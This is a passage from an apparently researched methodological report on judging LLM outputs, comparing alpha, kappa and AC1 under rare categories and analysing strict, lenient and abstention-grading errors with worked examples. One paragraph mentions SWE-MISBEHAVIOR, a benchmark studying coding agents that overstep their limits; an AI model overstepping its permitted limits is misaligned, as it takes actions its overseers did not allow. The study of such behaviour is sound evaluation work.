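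Hayes and Krippendorff show how much the weighting of disagreements can matter. Five coders rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3), with some ratings missing. Alpha was 0.48 with the ratings treated as unordered and 0.76 with them treated as ranks. About 95% of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, which count as minor when the ratings are ranked. Haldar and Hockenmaier also treated the ratings as ranks for MT-Bench, where a "tie" lies between a win for one model and a win for the other.

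The right choice is less obvious for honesty grades. Treating them as unordered is safer when a study measures abstention. Ranking them as correct, not attempted and incorrect would match how many scoring rules value them, but it would count confusion between "not attempted" and "incorrect" as a small disagreement, when it is the most important one for such a study. Researchers should decide before they see the codes, because the choice can change alpha by more than a quarter of the scale.

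The other coefficients have acquired extensions for most of these situations. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, extended AC1 to missing codes.

| Coefficient | More than two coders | Missing codes | Ordered categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | In Fleiss's version | Not in its original form | In weighted forms of Fleiss's version |
| Kappa | In Conger's version | Not in its original form | In weighted kappa |
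| Alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AC1 | Yes | Yes | In its weighted version, AC2 |

When no category dominates, the choice of coefficient matters little. Gwet recalculated another of Krippendorff's examples, in which four coders sorted 12 items into five categories and no category received more than a third of the codes. Alpha was 0.74, Conger's kappa 0.76 and AC1 0.78.

### Two hundred replies, coded twice

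The results differ greatly when one category is rare. In the invented example below, a person and a judge each code 200 replies as "abstained" or "not abstained". Abstentions are common in case A and rare in case B.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "abstained" | 90 | 5 |
| Both say "not abstained" | 90 | 175 |
| Only the person says "abstained" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the judge says "abstained" | 10 | 10 |
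| **Raw agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| **Alpha** | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| **AC1** | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In case A, each coder labels half the replies "abstained", so expected agreement is 0.5 for both kappa and AC1, and both coefficients equal (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80.

In case B, each coder uses "abstained" for 15 replies, or 7.5%. Kappa's expected agreement is 0.075² + 0.925², or 0.861. Perfect agreement would exceed this by only 0.139, and the observed agreement of 0.90 exceeds it by 0.039, so kappa is 0.039/0.139, or 0.28. For alpha, the two coders' 400 codes include 30 that are "abstained" and 370 that are not. Two codes drawn at random would differ with probability 0.139, and the observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.139, also 0.28. AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.075 × 0.925, or 0.139, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.139)/0.861, or 0.88.

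The numbers 0.861 and 0.139 add up to 1 because, when two coders use each category as often as each other, the quantity that AC1 treats as expected *agreement* is what kappa and alpha treat as expected *disagreement*. As a category gets rarer, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. A kappa of 0.7 and an AC1 of 0.7 therefore don't mean the same thing. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against describing AC1 with the verbal labels that researchers often attach to kappa, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80.

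If the person's codes are right, the judge in case B found only five of the 15 abstentions.

### The dispute over rare categories

According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), alpha is the dominant coefficient in communication research and kappa in other fields, but complaints about both have grown since 2013, mainly that they drop sharply when nearly all the codes fall into one category. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used judges to evaluate recommendations of legal documents, argues that kappa and alpha divide by a number that shrinks towards zero in such data, and so give deceptively low scores to coders who agree most of the time.

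In an extreme example from Gwet's 2008 paper, two coders classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree on 118 of them, or 94%, but pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet calls this the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 for the same table is 0.94. However, in all 118 agreements, both coders say the person has the trait. One coder classifies two people as not having it and the other classifies five, with no overlap, so the table contains no evidence that these coders can recognise the absence of the trait.

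A better argument for AC1 comes from the model in the same paper. Suppose two coders each classify 95% of abstentions and 95% of other replies correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of replies, however common abstentions are. But kappa will be 0.81 if half the replies are abstentions, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.25 if 2% are, although the coders' accuracy is the same in each case.

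This could explain how the 200 replies were coded. Two such coders would produce almost exactly the counts in the table if 50% of the replies in case A and about 2.8% of those in case B were true abstentions. The judge would then be as accurate in B as in A, and the person's codes would be no better than the judge's.

Krippendorff's side cares whether the codes can be relied on. Alpha is zero when coders can't tell the items apart, and when almost every item belongs to one category, coders have little chance to show that they can. The favourable reading of case B also supports this position. If 2.8% of the 200 replies are abstentions, there are only five or six, but the judge labels 15 replies "abstained", so about ten of those codes are wrong. A published abstention rate of 7.5% would be nearly three times the true rate. The coders may not have got worse, but kappa and alpha fall because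 the "abstained" code has become much less useful.

AC1 also lacks a meaningful zero. Hayes and Krippendorff require a reliability coefficient to be zero when the codes have no statistical relationship to the items. If a program that labels a random 7.5% of replies "abstained" replaced the judge in case B, it would agree with the person on about 86% of replies. Its kappa would be about zero, but its AC1 would be 0.84, slightly below the actual judge's 0.88.

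Real data show the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 people to assess documents found by search systems. When asked whether a document fully resolved the search query, the annotators said yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for these answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Either figure implies that two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time, but that a second annotator agreed with a "yes" only about half the time, compared with 93% for a "no". The high AC1 therefore mostly reflects agreement about "no". The task is different from grading honesty, but a rare "yes" is much like a rare abstention.

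A low alpha doesn't prove that a judge is bad, though. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave each of six judges the same chatbot responses in six languages and measured whether its codes stayed the same. One code was whether the response refused the request:

| Judge | Requests for advice or automated decisions: matching codes | Alpha | Violent or criminal requests: matching codes | Alpha |
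|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |

The advice requests led to almost no refusals. GPT-4o mini coded none, so observed and expected disagreement were both zero and alpha was undefined. On the violent requests, where refusals were common, all three judges were very consistent. The zeros therefore show that the advice responses were the wrong material for testing whether these judges can recognise a refusal. This supports Krippendorff's reading of low-variation data, but also shows why a reader should not take an alpha of zero as proof of random coding.

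Researchers sometimes dismiss low kappa values too quickly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports that Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge, had a kappa of 0.85 with people on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. It attributes the negative values largely to prevalence. But when two coders disagree on only a few of many cases, kappa can be negative only if they never found a violation in the same case. Rarity explains why so few disagreements lowered kappa this far, but it doesn't show that the judge can find these violations.

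*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of models that run transit kiosks, has a similar problem. One human annotator gave the top score to 89 of 100 items, and the judge gave it to 73. The paper calls that annotator's near-zero weighted kappa an artefact of prevalence and reports that AC2 was between 0.81 and 0.89 for every pair of raters. But a weighted kappa near zero still means that the two raters agreed little better than chance, so the few items the annotator marked down weren't reliably the ones the other rater did.

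When alpha is low because the data are skewed, the practical remedy is usually a stratified sample with more of the rare category, since Krippendorff requires reliability data to represent the diversity of the material. Kappa and alpha then describe only the stratified sample and would usually be lower in the full run, so a report should give the mix of categories in both the sample and the full run.

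Researchers can reasonably report more than one coefficient if they choose them in advance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), in which two annotators labelled 120 episodes, specified both kappa and AC1 before the study. For one question in the second round, raw agreement was 0.742, kappa 0.306 and AC1 0.595. Without the advance specification, the researchers might have been tempted to choose between kappa and AC1 after seeing the results. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, another adjusted form of kappa. With two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to the raw figure. It would be 0.80 in both case A and case B.

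### What a coefficient leaves out

No coefficient shows which errors a judge makes. In the next invented comparison, a person has correctly coded 200 replies, 15 of them as abstentions. Judge B is the judge from case B. Judge C is much better than judge B at finding abstentions but has more false alarms, and judge D codes every reply "not abstained".

| | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
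| Abstentions found | 5 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| False alarms | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Alpha | 0.28 | 0.53 | −0.04 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| **Sensitivity** | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| **Specificity** | 95% | 90% | 100% |

AC1 is highest for the judge that never finds an abstention and lowest for the one that finds nearly all of them, so a researcher who used it to choose an abstention judge would pick the worst of the three.

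Kappa and alpha rank the judges more sensibly, but interpreting their values also requires the last two rows. Judge C has about the same error rates as the judge in case A, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, but its kappa is 0.54 instead of 0.80 because abstentions are rarer. Judge B's kappa is lower still, at 0.28, mostly because it misses abstentions. Someone who saw only the 0.28 couldn't separate the effect of rare abstentions from the effect of missed ones.

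Kappa, alpha and AC1 also treat the two coders alike, so they can't show the direction of the errors. If judge C's codes and the person's codes were swapped, all three coefficients would stay the same, but sensitivity would be 14 out of 33, or 42%, and specificity would be 99%. The judge would then report 15 abstentions when there are 33, instead of 33 when there are 15. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the person was systematically stricter than the judge, which the kappa of 0.78 could not show.

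*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tests how well models decide which studies belong in a literature review. It uses AC1 because relevant studies are rare, but also counts the relevant studies each model wrongly excludes, since models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how many they miss.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as if the person is always right. If the person is only a second coder, a fairer measure is the share of all "abstained" codes, from either coder, that the other coder matched. In case B that share is 10 out of 30 (33%) for "abstained" and 350 out of 370 (95%) for "not abstained".

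### Intervals and required minimums

Another sample of replies would give a somewhat different coefficient, so a single value needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing data, allowing items to repeat, and recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

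Hayes and Krippendorff did this 10,000 times with the newspaper ratings. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The share of recalculated values that fall below a required minimum is roughly the estimated probability that the true alpha is below it. That probability was 95% for a minimum of 0.80, which content analysts commonly treat as good, and 1.25% for a minimum of 0.70. This estimate is more useful than testing whether agreement is better than chance, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider irrelevant, because codes can easily be better than random and still be too unreliable to use.

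Their interval is probably too narrow because they resampled pairs of ratings. Five coders produce ten pairs for a single article, and those pairs aren't independent. Gwet (2015) used a formula that treats the article as the unit. He treated the ratings as evenly spaced, which hardly changes alpha, and got an interval from 0.67 to 0.84. When he also treated the coders as a sample, the interval widened to between 0.63 and 0.89. By a rough calculation from his standard errors, the probability that alpha is below 0.70 rises from about 1% to 9%, and to 19% if the coders are also treated as a sample.

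For a judge, it is therefore better to resample whole replies, keeping all the codes for each reply together. If several models answered the same questions, it is safer to resample whole questions. The judge is fixed, because its score applies to one version with one prompt, but the people who coded the reference set are usually a sample of those who could have coded it. An interval that ignores this sampling applies only to agreement with those particular people.

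By the standard large-sample formulas, the interval for kappa on the 200 replies is 0.72 to 0.88 in case A and 0.05 to 0.51 in case B. The interval for AC1 in case B is only 0.83 to 0.94. The 200 replies are enough to measure overall agreement precisely, but 15 abstentions are too few to show how well the judge recognises abstentions (the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 15% to 58%). This matters for the dispute over rare categories because kappa's wide interval reflects that lack of evidence, while AC1's narrow interval does not.

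A bootstrap can't produce a useful interval when the sample contains no disagreements. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compared its judge with a Claude model on 30 items, and they agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1. Every resample would show perfect agreement too, so the interval would run from 1 to 1. An exact binomial calculation is more informative because it shows that, with 30 matches in a random sample of 30, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 88%.

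## Errors in grading factual correctness

Strict errors, where a judge marks a correct reply as wrong, make a model look less accurate than it is, and lenient errors make it look more accurate. Two judges can therefore agree with human graders equally often and still distort a score in opposite directions, so researchers need to count each kind of error separately and read the misgraded replies.

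### Which way the errors point

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules. GPT-4o graded the answers against the agency's official replies. As a check, two of the researchers graded answers that GPT-4o had itself written. The table gives shares of all the answers in the check:

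| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge made 12 times as many strict errors (failing a correct answer) as lenient ones (passing an incorrect answer). Part of that gap arises because 72% of the answers were correct, and only correct answers can be wrongly failed. The judge was still clearly strict, failing 15% of the answers that people accepted and passing 3% of those they rejected. This gave GPT-4o a score of 62%, compared with 72% under the people's grades. If GPT-4o favoured its own answers, the effect was too small to offset its strictness.

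Chae and colleagues mention that the judge failed some accurate answers for not being specific enough, although a person would have accepted them, and others for being more specific than a short official answer. Both errors make sense if the judge treats one official answer as the only standard. The prompt also included an instruction to check that an answer was "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so the codebook may account for some of the strictness.

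### Incomplete reference answers

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found an even more lopsided pattern on short factual questions. A judge that saw only the reference answers made 5 lenient and 66 strict errors in 624 answers, and most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. Other references were out of date. For example, the judge failed the answer "Columbus" for the largest city in Ohio because the references name Cleveland, which Columbus has overtaken. When the researchers audited the lists of reference answers for 52 questions, they found 11 partly wrong.

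Retrieved facts helped judges recognize many correct answers that had been marked wrong. In 26 cases, a public dataset marked an answer incorrect but people found it factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

Feng and colleagues then built a grader called FactForm. A model searches Wikipedia using the question alone, so the answer can't influence the evidence, and writes a short note. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it checks the note, and if the note doesn't cover the point, it uses its own knowledge. A program converts the judge's choices into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers ran FactForm and eight other graders on 998 new answers. People labelled 384 of these answers as correct or incorrect. The lenient error is the average score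 given to incorrect answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which correct answers score below 1.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Judge, references only, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Judge, references only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

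Compared with the simple correct-or-incorrect judge, FactForm more than halved the strict error but nearly tripled the lenient error. In one case, FactForm accepted "9" when the answer was 8 because a loosely worded note listed both forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale as a gale. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the test. At these error rates, the simple judge would make fewer errors overall if fewer than about 28% of a model's answers were correct, which can happen on a very hard test.

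The result also has limits. The people who labelled the answers were colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, one of the arrangements that Krippendorff warns can inflate agreement. FactForm's advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. And on answers that the dataset marked correct, the simple judge was more accurate than FactForm, so facts are most useful where the references are weak. (For numbers, an acceptable range in the reference answer removes some strict errors without any retrieval.)

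*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to grade by the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge that departs from an outdated reference will sometimes be right, but the scores don't show which standard it applied to which reply.

Letting the judge decline to grade doesn't solve the problem. In four earlier graders that Feng and colleagues tested, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, although each grader marked fewer than 30 answers this way. Excluding them from the score would therefore remove mostly correct answers.

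### What the judge is shown

A judge can't detect a conflict between a reply and source material it hasn't seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example in which a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't settle the question. This looked like an honest admission of ignorance, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

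Three judges graded 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. With it, they scored 0.78 to 0.80. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing document. A more capable judge may have learned more facts, but it still can't check a claim against a document it hasn't been given.

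A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check sentences in news summaries with different material to hand:

| Material besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.57 |
| A reference summary written by a person | 85% | 0.55 |
| The news article | 31% | 0.77 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.62 |

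Adding a good reference summary to the article more than doubled the strict errors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge flagged true sentences because they were missing from the reference, which is the same problem as an incomplete list of reference answers. The reference helped on questions with one correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.65 with only the question and the reply, 0.85 with background knowledge added, and 0.92 with the reference answer added instead. Tests like SimpleQA consist of such questions, so their references are useful as long as they are correct.

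The relevance of the material given to the judge matters more than the amount. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, the judge found 93% of the marked errors when it had the whole source and 91% when it had only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. With the excerpts, it also raised slightly more false alarms. Supplying the wrong document was worse than supplying none, increasing the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

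The three researchers work at a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set beforehand. The benefit of showing the source is still well supported, because the comparison on 1,100 claims used the dataset's own labels. The news result is less certain because it comes from one judge and one dataset, and because a second model determined whether the errors the judge flagged matched those that people had marked.

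### Judges that are too generous

Most errors seem to be lenient in some tasks where the judge has to decide how much a flaw matters. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and had four models grade them using a reference solution with marks for each step. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark as an expert on 37.7% of the answers and differed by at least two points on 28.7%. A second person, who regraded 50 of the answers, gave the same mark as the expert on 82% and never differed by that much.

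The researchers reviewed Gemini's 64 largest disagreements and attributed 26 to differences over how severely to penalise a mistake, often because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from an error. Another 20 involved logical gaps that the expert penalised more heavily. In one case, Gemini correctly identified a student's algebra error in the second line but still awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. This review is decent evidence that Gemini was too generous in the worst cases, but the overall figures measure only the size of the differences, so they don't show that its marks were too high on average.

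Gemini did better on solutions that language models had written for the same problems, matching the expert on 67.6%. That figure is more relevant to grading other models. The difference also shows that a judge's error rate on one kind of text may not apply to another.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a university assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 graded the correctness of its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The people's grades averaged 1.24 and GPT-5.4's averaged 1.44. Kappa between GPT-5.4's grades and the people's median grades was only 0.144. Some of the disagreement may come from the task, since alpha among the three people was 0.687, just above the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Kappa rose to 0.463 on answers from a less compressed version of the assistant's model.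 Farinas and colleagues think judges agree more with people on better answers, but the two versions also ran on different systems.

For short factual questions, such as the trivia and fire-safety ones, the judge mainly compares an answer with a reference. If the reference covers only some of the right answers, a careful judge will wrongly reject the others. An exam answer, however, can contain a mistake and still earn marks, so the judge has to notice what is wrong or missing and decide how much to deduct. It can easily be too lenient when the answer is fluent and its conclusion plausible. The human graders also applied different standards, as the exam markers required each step in writing, whereas Feng and colleagues' labellers accepted any answer without a material factual error.

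*LegalScope* (2026) found a similar contrast within one field. Its automatic grades correlated at 0.91 with reviewers' grades on legal exam questions but at only 0.31 on real cases. Answers to the real cases often cited plausible rules fluently but missed a condition or added facts. The real cases came from only ten prompts, and a correlation can't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

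A few control answers can show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, without any human grading. *GPBam* (2026), a test on German public-law exams, has its judges grade three extra answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. A low grade for the reference solution would suggest that the judge is too strict, and a high grade for either of the others would suggest that it is too lenient. Controls of this kind catch only large errors.

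### Errors that reverse a comparison

A judge that is too strict has little effect on a ranking if it is equally strict with every model. Suppose model A is correct on 60% of questions and model B on 57%. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of each model's correct answers, the scores are 54% and 51%, and A still leads. But if A tends to phrase its answers differently from the reference answers, the judge might fail 15% of A's correct answers and 5% of B's. Then A scores 51% and B scores 54%, although the judge makes about as many errors as before.

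Feng and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind between rules for stating confidence, rather than between models. A confidence rule gives each answer a probability of being correct. Researchers can compare rules by the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the answer's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), where lower is better. For one correct answer, the model's own stated confidence was 1.00 and an adjusted rule gave 0.72. When the answer is labeled correct, the stated confidence scores better (0 against 0.08). Exact matching marked the answer wrong because its wording differed from the reference, so the adjusted rule scored better (0.52 against 1).

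If a comparison means rule A's Brier score minus rule B's, grading errors change it by

−2 × average of (*a* − *b*)(*s* − *y*)

where *a* and *b* are the two rules' probabilities for an answer, *s* is the grader's score and *y* is the people's label. In the example, this is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1), or −0.56, a shift towards the adjusted rule. An error has no effect where the two rules agree. Strict errors always favour the less confident rule, so they add up if the same rule is less confident on most of the affected answers.

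In a pilot with 141 answers, exact matching marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong, but none of the 26 wrong answers as correct. The rules it selected scored 0.239 better than the models' own confidence under exact matching, but 0.103 worse under people's labels. If a system gave only answers with a probability of at least 0.8, the selected rules would have made it withhold 57 more correct answers per 100, but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the rules were only 0.017 worse, with an interval that included zero, so the reversal is well established only in the pilot.

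Language-model judges were less misleading than exact matching. Across all the pilot answers, every judge tested chose the same rule as people did. For a group of 20 answers, one judge chose the wrong rule. When the researchers shuffled its errors among answers with the same human label, keeping the errors' sizes but changing their positions, it chose wrongly in only 8.2% of the shuffles. This fits the idea that scattered errors seldom reverse a comparison, but the evidence is thin, and another judge that chose wrongly for the same group still did so in 46% of the shuffles.

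Lenient errors can hide a difference between two systems, as the university assistant shows. Human graders' average correctness grade rose from 1.24 to 1.43 when the less compressed version of the model wrote the answers. The judge's average rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48, so someone relying on the judge would have missed most of the improvement. Researchers should therefore calculate strict and lenient error rates separately for each model they compare, at least when the models have similar scores. Statistical corrections can then help if they account for differences in error rates between models.

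### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so graders often split it up. FActScore, published in 2023, divided texts into "atomic" facts and reported the share that a knowledge source supported. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) added a web search for each fact. The procedure still has three steps, and each can introduce errors:

- **Splitting.** A model extracts the claims. It may miss one or remove a qualification, turning "the bridge opened in 1932, but only to pedestrians" into "the bridge opened in 1932". It may also turn an error that the answer merely reports into one that it asserts.
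- **Retrieval.** A search finds evidence for each claim. If it returns the wrong document, the judge may flag a true claim or accept a false one.
- **Verdict.** The judge decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.

Checking only the judge's verdicts overstates the accuracy of the whole procedure. Suppose that splitting preserves 95% of claims, retrieval finds the right evidence for 90%, and the judge gives the right verdict on 92%. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, only 79% of claims pass all three steps correctly, but checking only the verdicts would give an accuracy of 92%.

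*LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a language model to write an encyclopedia, had an expert check its judge's verdicts on a sample of 99 claims. The expert saw each claim with the evidence and verdict, and said whether the verdict was right. The expert couldn't have discovered that the search had missed a better source, and seeing the verdict first may have raised agreement. The judge had rated 33 claims as supported, 33 as contradicted and 33 as unsettled, while the expert rated 37 as supported, 24 as contradicted and 38 as unsettled. The main difficulty was telling evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't mention it.

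The paper concludes that the disagreements largely cancel out and that its headline figure of 68.4% supported claims is reliable. But cancellation in a balanced sample doesn't carry over to the full run, where 30.5% of claims were unsettled and only about 1% were contradicted. Many of the claims that the expert moved to "supported" in the sample must have come from the contradicted group. A rough calculation from the published agreement rates puts the supported share between 60% and 69% under the expert's verdicts.

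A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores a judge's findings by the reason the judge gives, and cites earlier work in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage didn't justify. Reading the reasons can help separate a retrieval error from a verdict error.

Published laboratory results show how much can depend on these graders. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for four models from 2024 and 2025:

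| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

When scored by claim, o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o, but when scored by reply it did slightly worse, perhaps because its replies contained more claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people who independently assessed the extracted claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, much as Cecil and Freedman found with medical replies.

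Given these figures, the sample probably included an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as incorrect. If people had disagreed with it on 25% of a random sample of the claims in the table, at least 12% of the sampled claims would have to be ones that the grader passed and people marked as incorrect. That is hard to reconcile with the grader finding more errors than people did. The 75% agreement rate therefore can't show how accurate an error rate of 4.5% is. Checking that would require separate agreement rates for the claims the grader flagged and those it passed, and a check for claims it never extracted.

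## Errors in grading abstention and hedged answers

When a judge mistakes a model's answer for an abstention, the model gets undeserved credit for caution if the question has no answer, but loses credit for answering if it has one. It is therefore simpler to count false and missed abstentions, separately for questions that a model should and shouldn't answer, than to count strict and lenient errors.

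### Three checks against human codes

*AbstentionBench* asks models questions from 20 datasets, many of them with no proper answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied whether search tools make models worse at declining such questions. *AgentAbstain* tests agents, which can act (by cancelling a flight, for example) as well as reply. All three compared an abstention judge with people:

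| Check | Replies | Written by | Human codes | Agreement | False abstentions | Missed abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AbstentionBench* | 150 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | Three authors, after discussion | 88% | About 8 | About 10 |
| Xie and colleagues | 100 | GPT-4o mini | One person | 84% | 10 | 6 |
| *AgentAbstain*, first check | 200 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash | Majority of three authors | 98% | 4 | 0 |
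| *AgentAbstain*, second check | 80 | The same three models | Majority of three outsiders | 97.5% | 1 | 1 |

The errors have no common direction, and even within *AbstentionBench* the direction differs between judges. The paper gives only rates for its three judges, but the counts in the last two columns below fit those rates if 60 of the 150 test replies were abstentions.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False abstentions | Missed abstentions |
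|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 2 | 14 |

All three judges made 16 to 18 errors, but most of the two larger judges' errors were missed abstentions. The researchers chose the smallest judge to save money, since it was about as accurate as the others and had the best recall. Its false positives and missed abstentions also nearly cancel in this sample, so it would count 58 abstentions where people found 60, while the other two would count 48. That advantage would disappear if abstentions were rare. If 5% of a model's replies were abstentions and the error rates stayed the same, the smallest judge would count about 13% as abstentions and GPT-4o about 6%.

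The check also leaves out the replies used for one of the paper's main results, that training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average. Neither of the models that wrote the checked replies is a reasoning model, and the sample contains none of the mathematics and science questions that the researchers added to study reasoning.

Another problem is that the judge may be influenced by the expected label in its prompt, mentioned earlier. In the check, about one in seven of the small judge's abstention codes was false. Yet in the full benchmark, for most models and datasets, nearly all the abstentions it found were on questions that a model should decline. Few of its false abstentions can therefore have fallen on answerable questions, as would happen if the judge used the label. There may be a more innocent explanation, since models may hedge less when a question has an answer, and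 the researchers had balanced the sample to include replies of every kind.

Xie and colleagues adapted the same prompt and removed the expected label, but kept a field for the reference answer. For one unanswerable question in their examples, the reference answer is "Clarify the event; refrain from guessing", which reveals the label anyway if the judge receives it. The check is weak because one person coded the replies, all the questions were unanswerable, and GPT-4o mini judged its own replies. Xie and colleagues describe the errors as leaning towards false abstentions, but the split was 10 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time if both kinds of error were equally likely. They also say that the bias doesn't favour any particular model, but they can't establish that from a single model's replies. Three different judges agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention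 codes, more often than the default judge agreed with the human coder.

One rule in the judge's prompt could affect the main result. Under the rule for searching, a model that expresses uncertainty but still tries to answer has not abstained, although elsewhere in the prompt explicit uncertainty counts as a sign of abstention. If the judge applies the stricter rule mainly to models with a search tool, those models will seem to abstain less than models without one, even when their replies are worded the same way. GPT-4o mini's abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 53.5% without search to 47.6% with it, a difference small enough for the wording of a rule to matter.

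*AgentAbstain* has the most reassuring figures. In the first formal check, held after the rules were changed to include partial abstentions, the judge identified all of the roughly 64 abstentions that the human majority had identified, plus four more. Widening a category tends to produce this kind of overcounting. For the second check, three people from outside the project coded replies to tasks that the first check hadn't covered, and the judge did about as well. This largely answers the worry that the researchers had tested the rules on the same replies that they used to develop them.

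The judge's prompt also states whether the agent should act or abstain. According to the paper, the test of hints mentioned earlier concerned the task category, so it may not show the effect of this stronger hint. The high agreement also comes from one judge, GPT-5.4. Given the same prompt, it matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 replies, while GLM-5 matched on 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 87.7%.

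### Replies that are hard to classify

None of these checks breaks down its errors by type of reply, but the rules show where coders are likely to disagree.

Answers with disclaimers are the most obvious case where careful coders could disagree, because the *AbstentionBench* prompt doesn't define the "sufficient" caveats that turn an answer into an abstention. For questions whose answers change over time, an approximate answer with a note about the model's knowledge cut-off can count as an abstention. If a model gives a city's population and adds that its information may be out of date, one coder could call this an answer and another an abstention.

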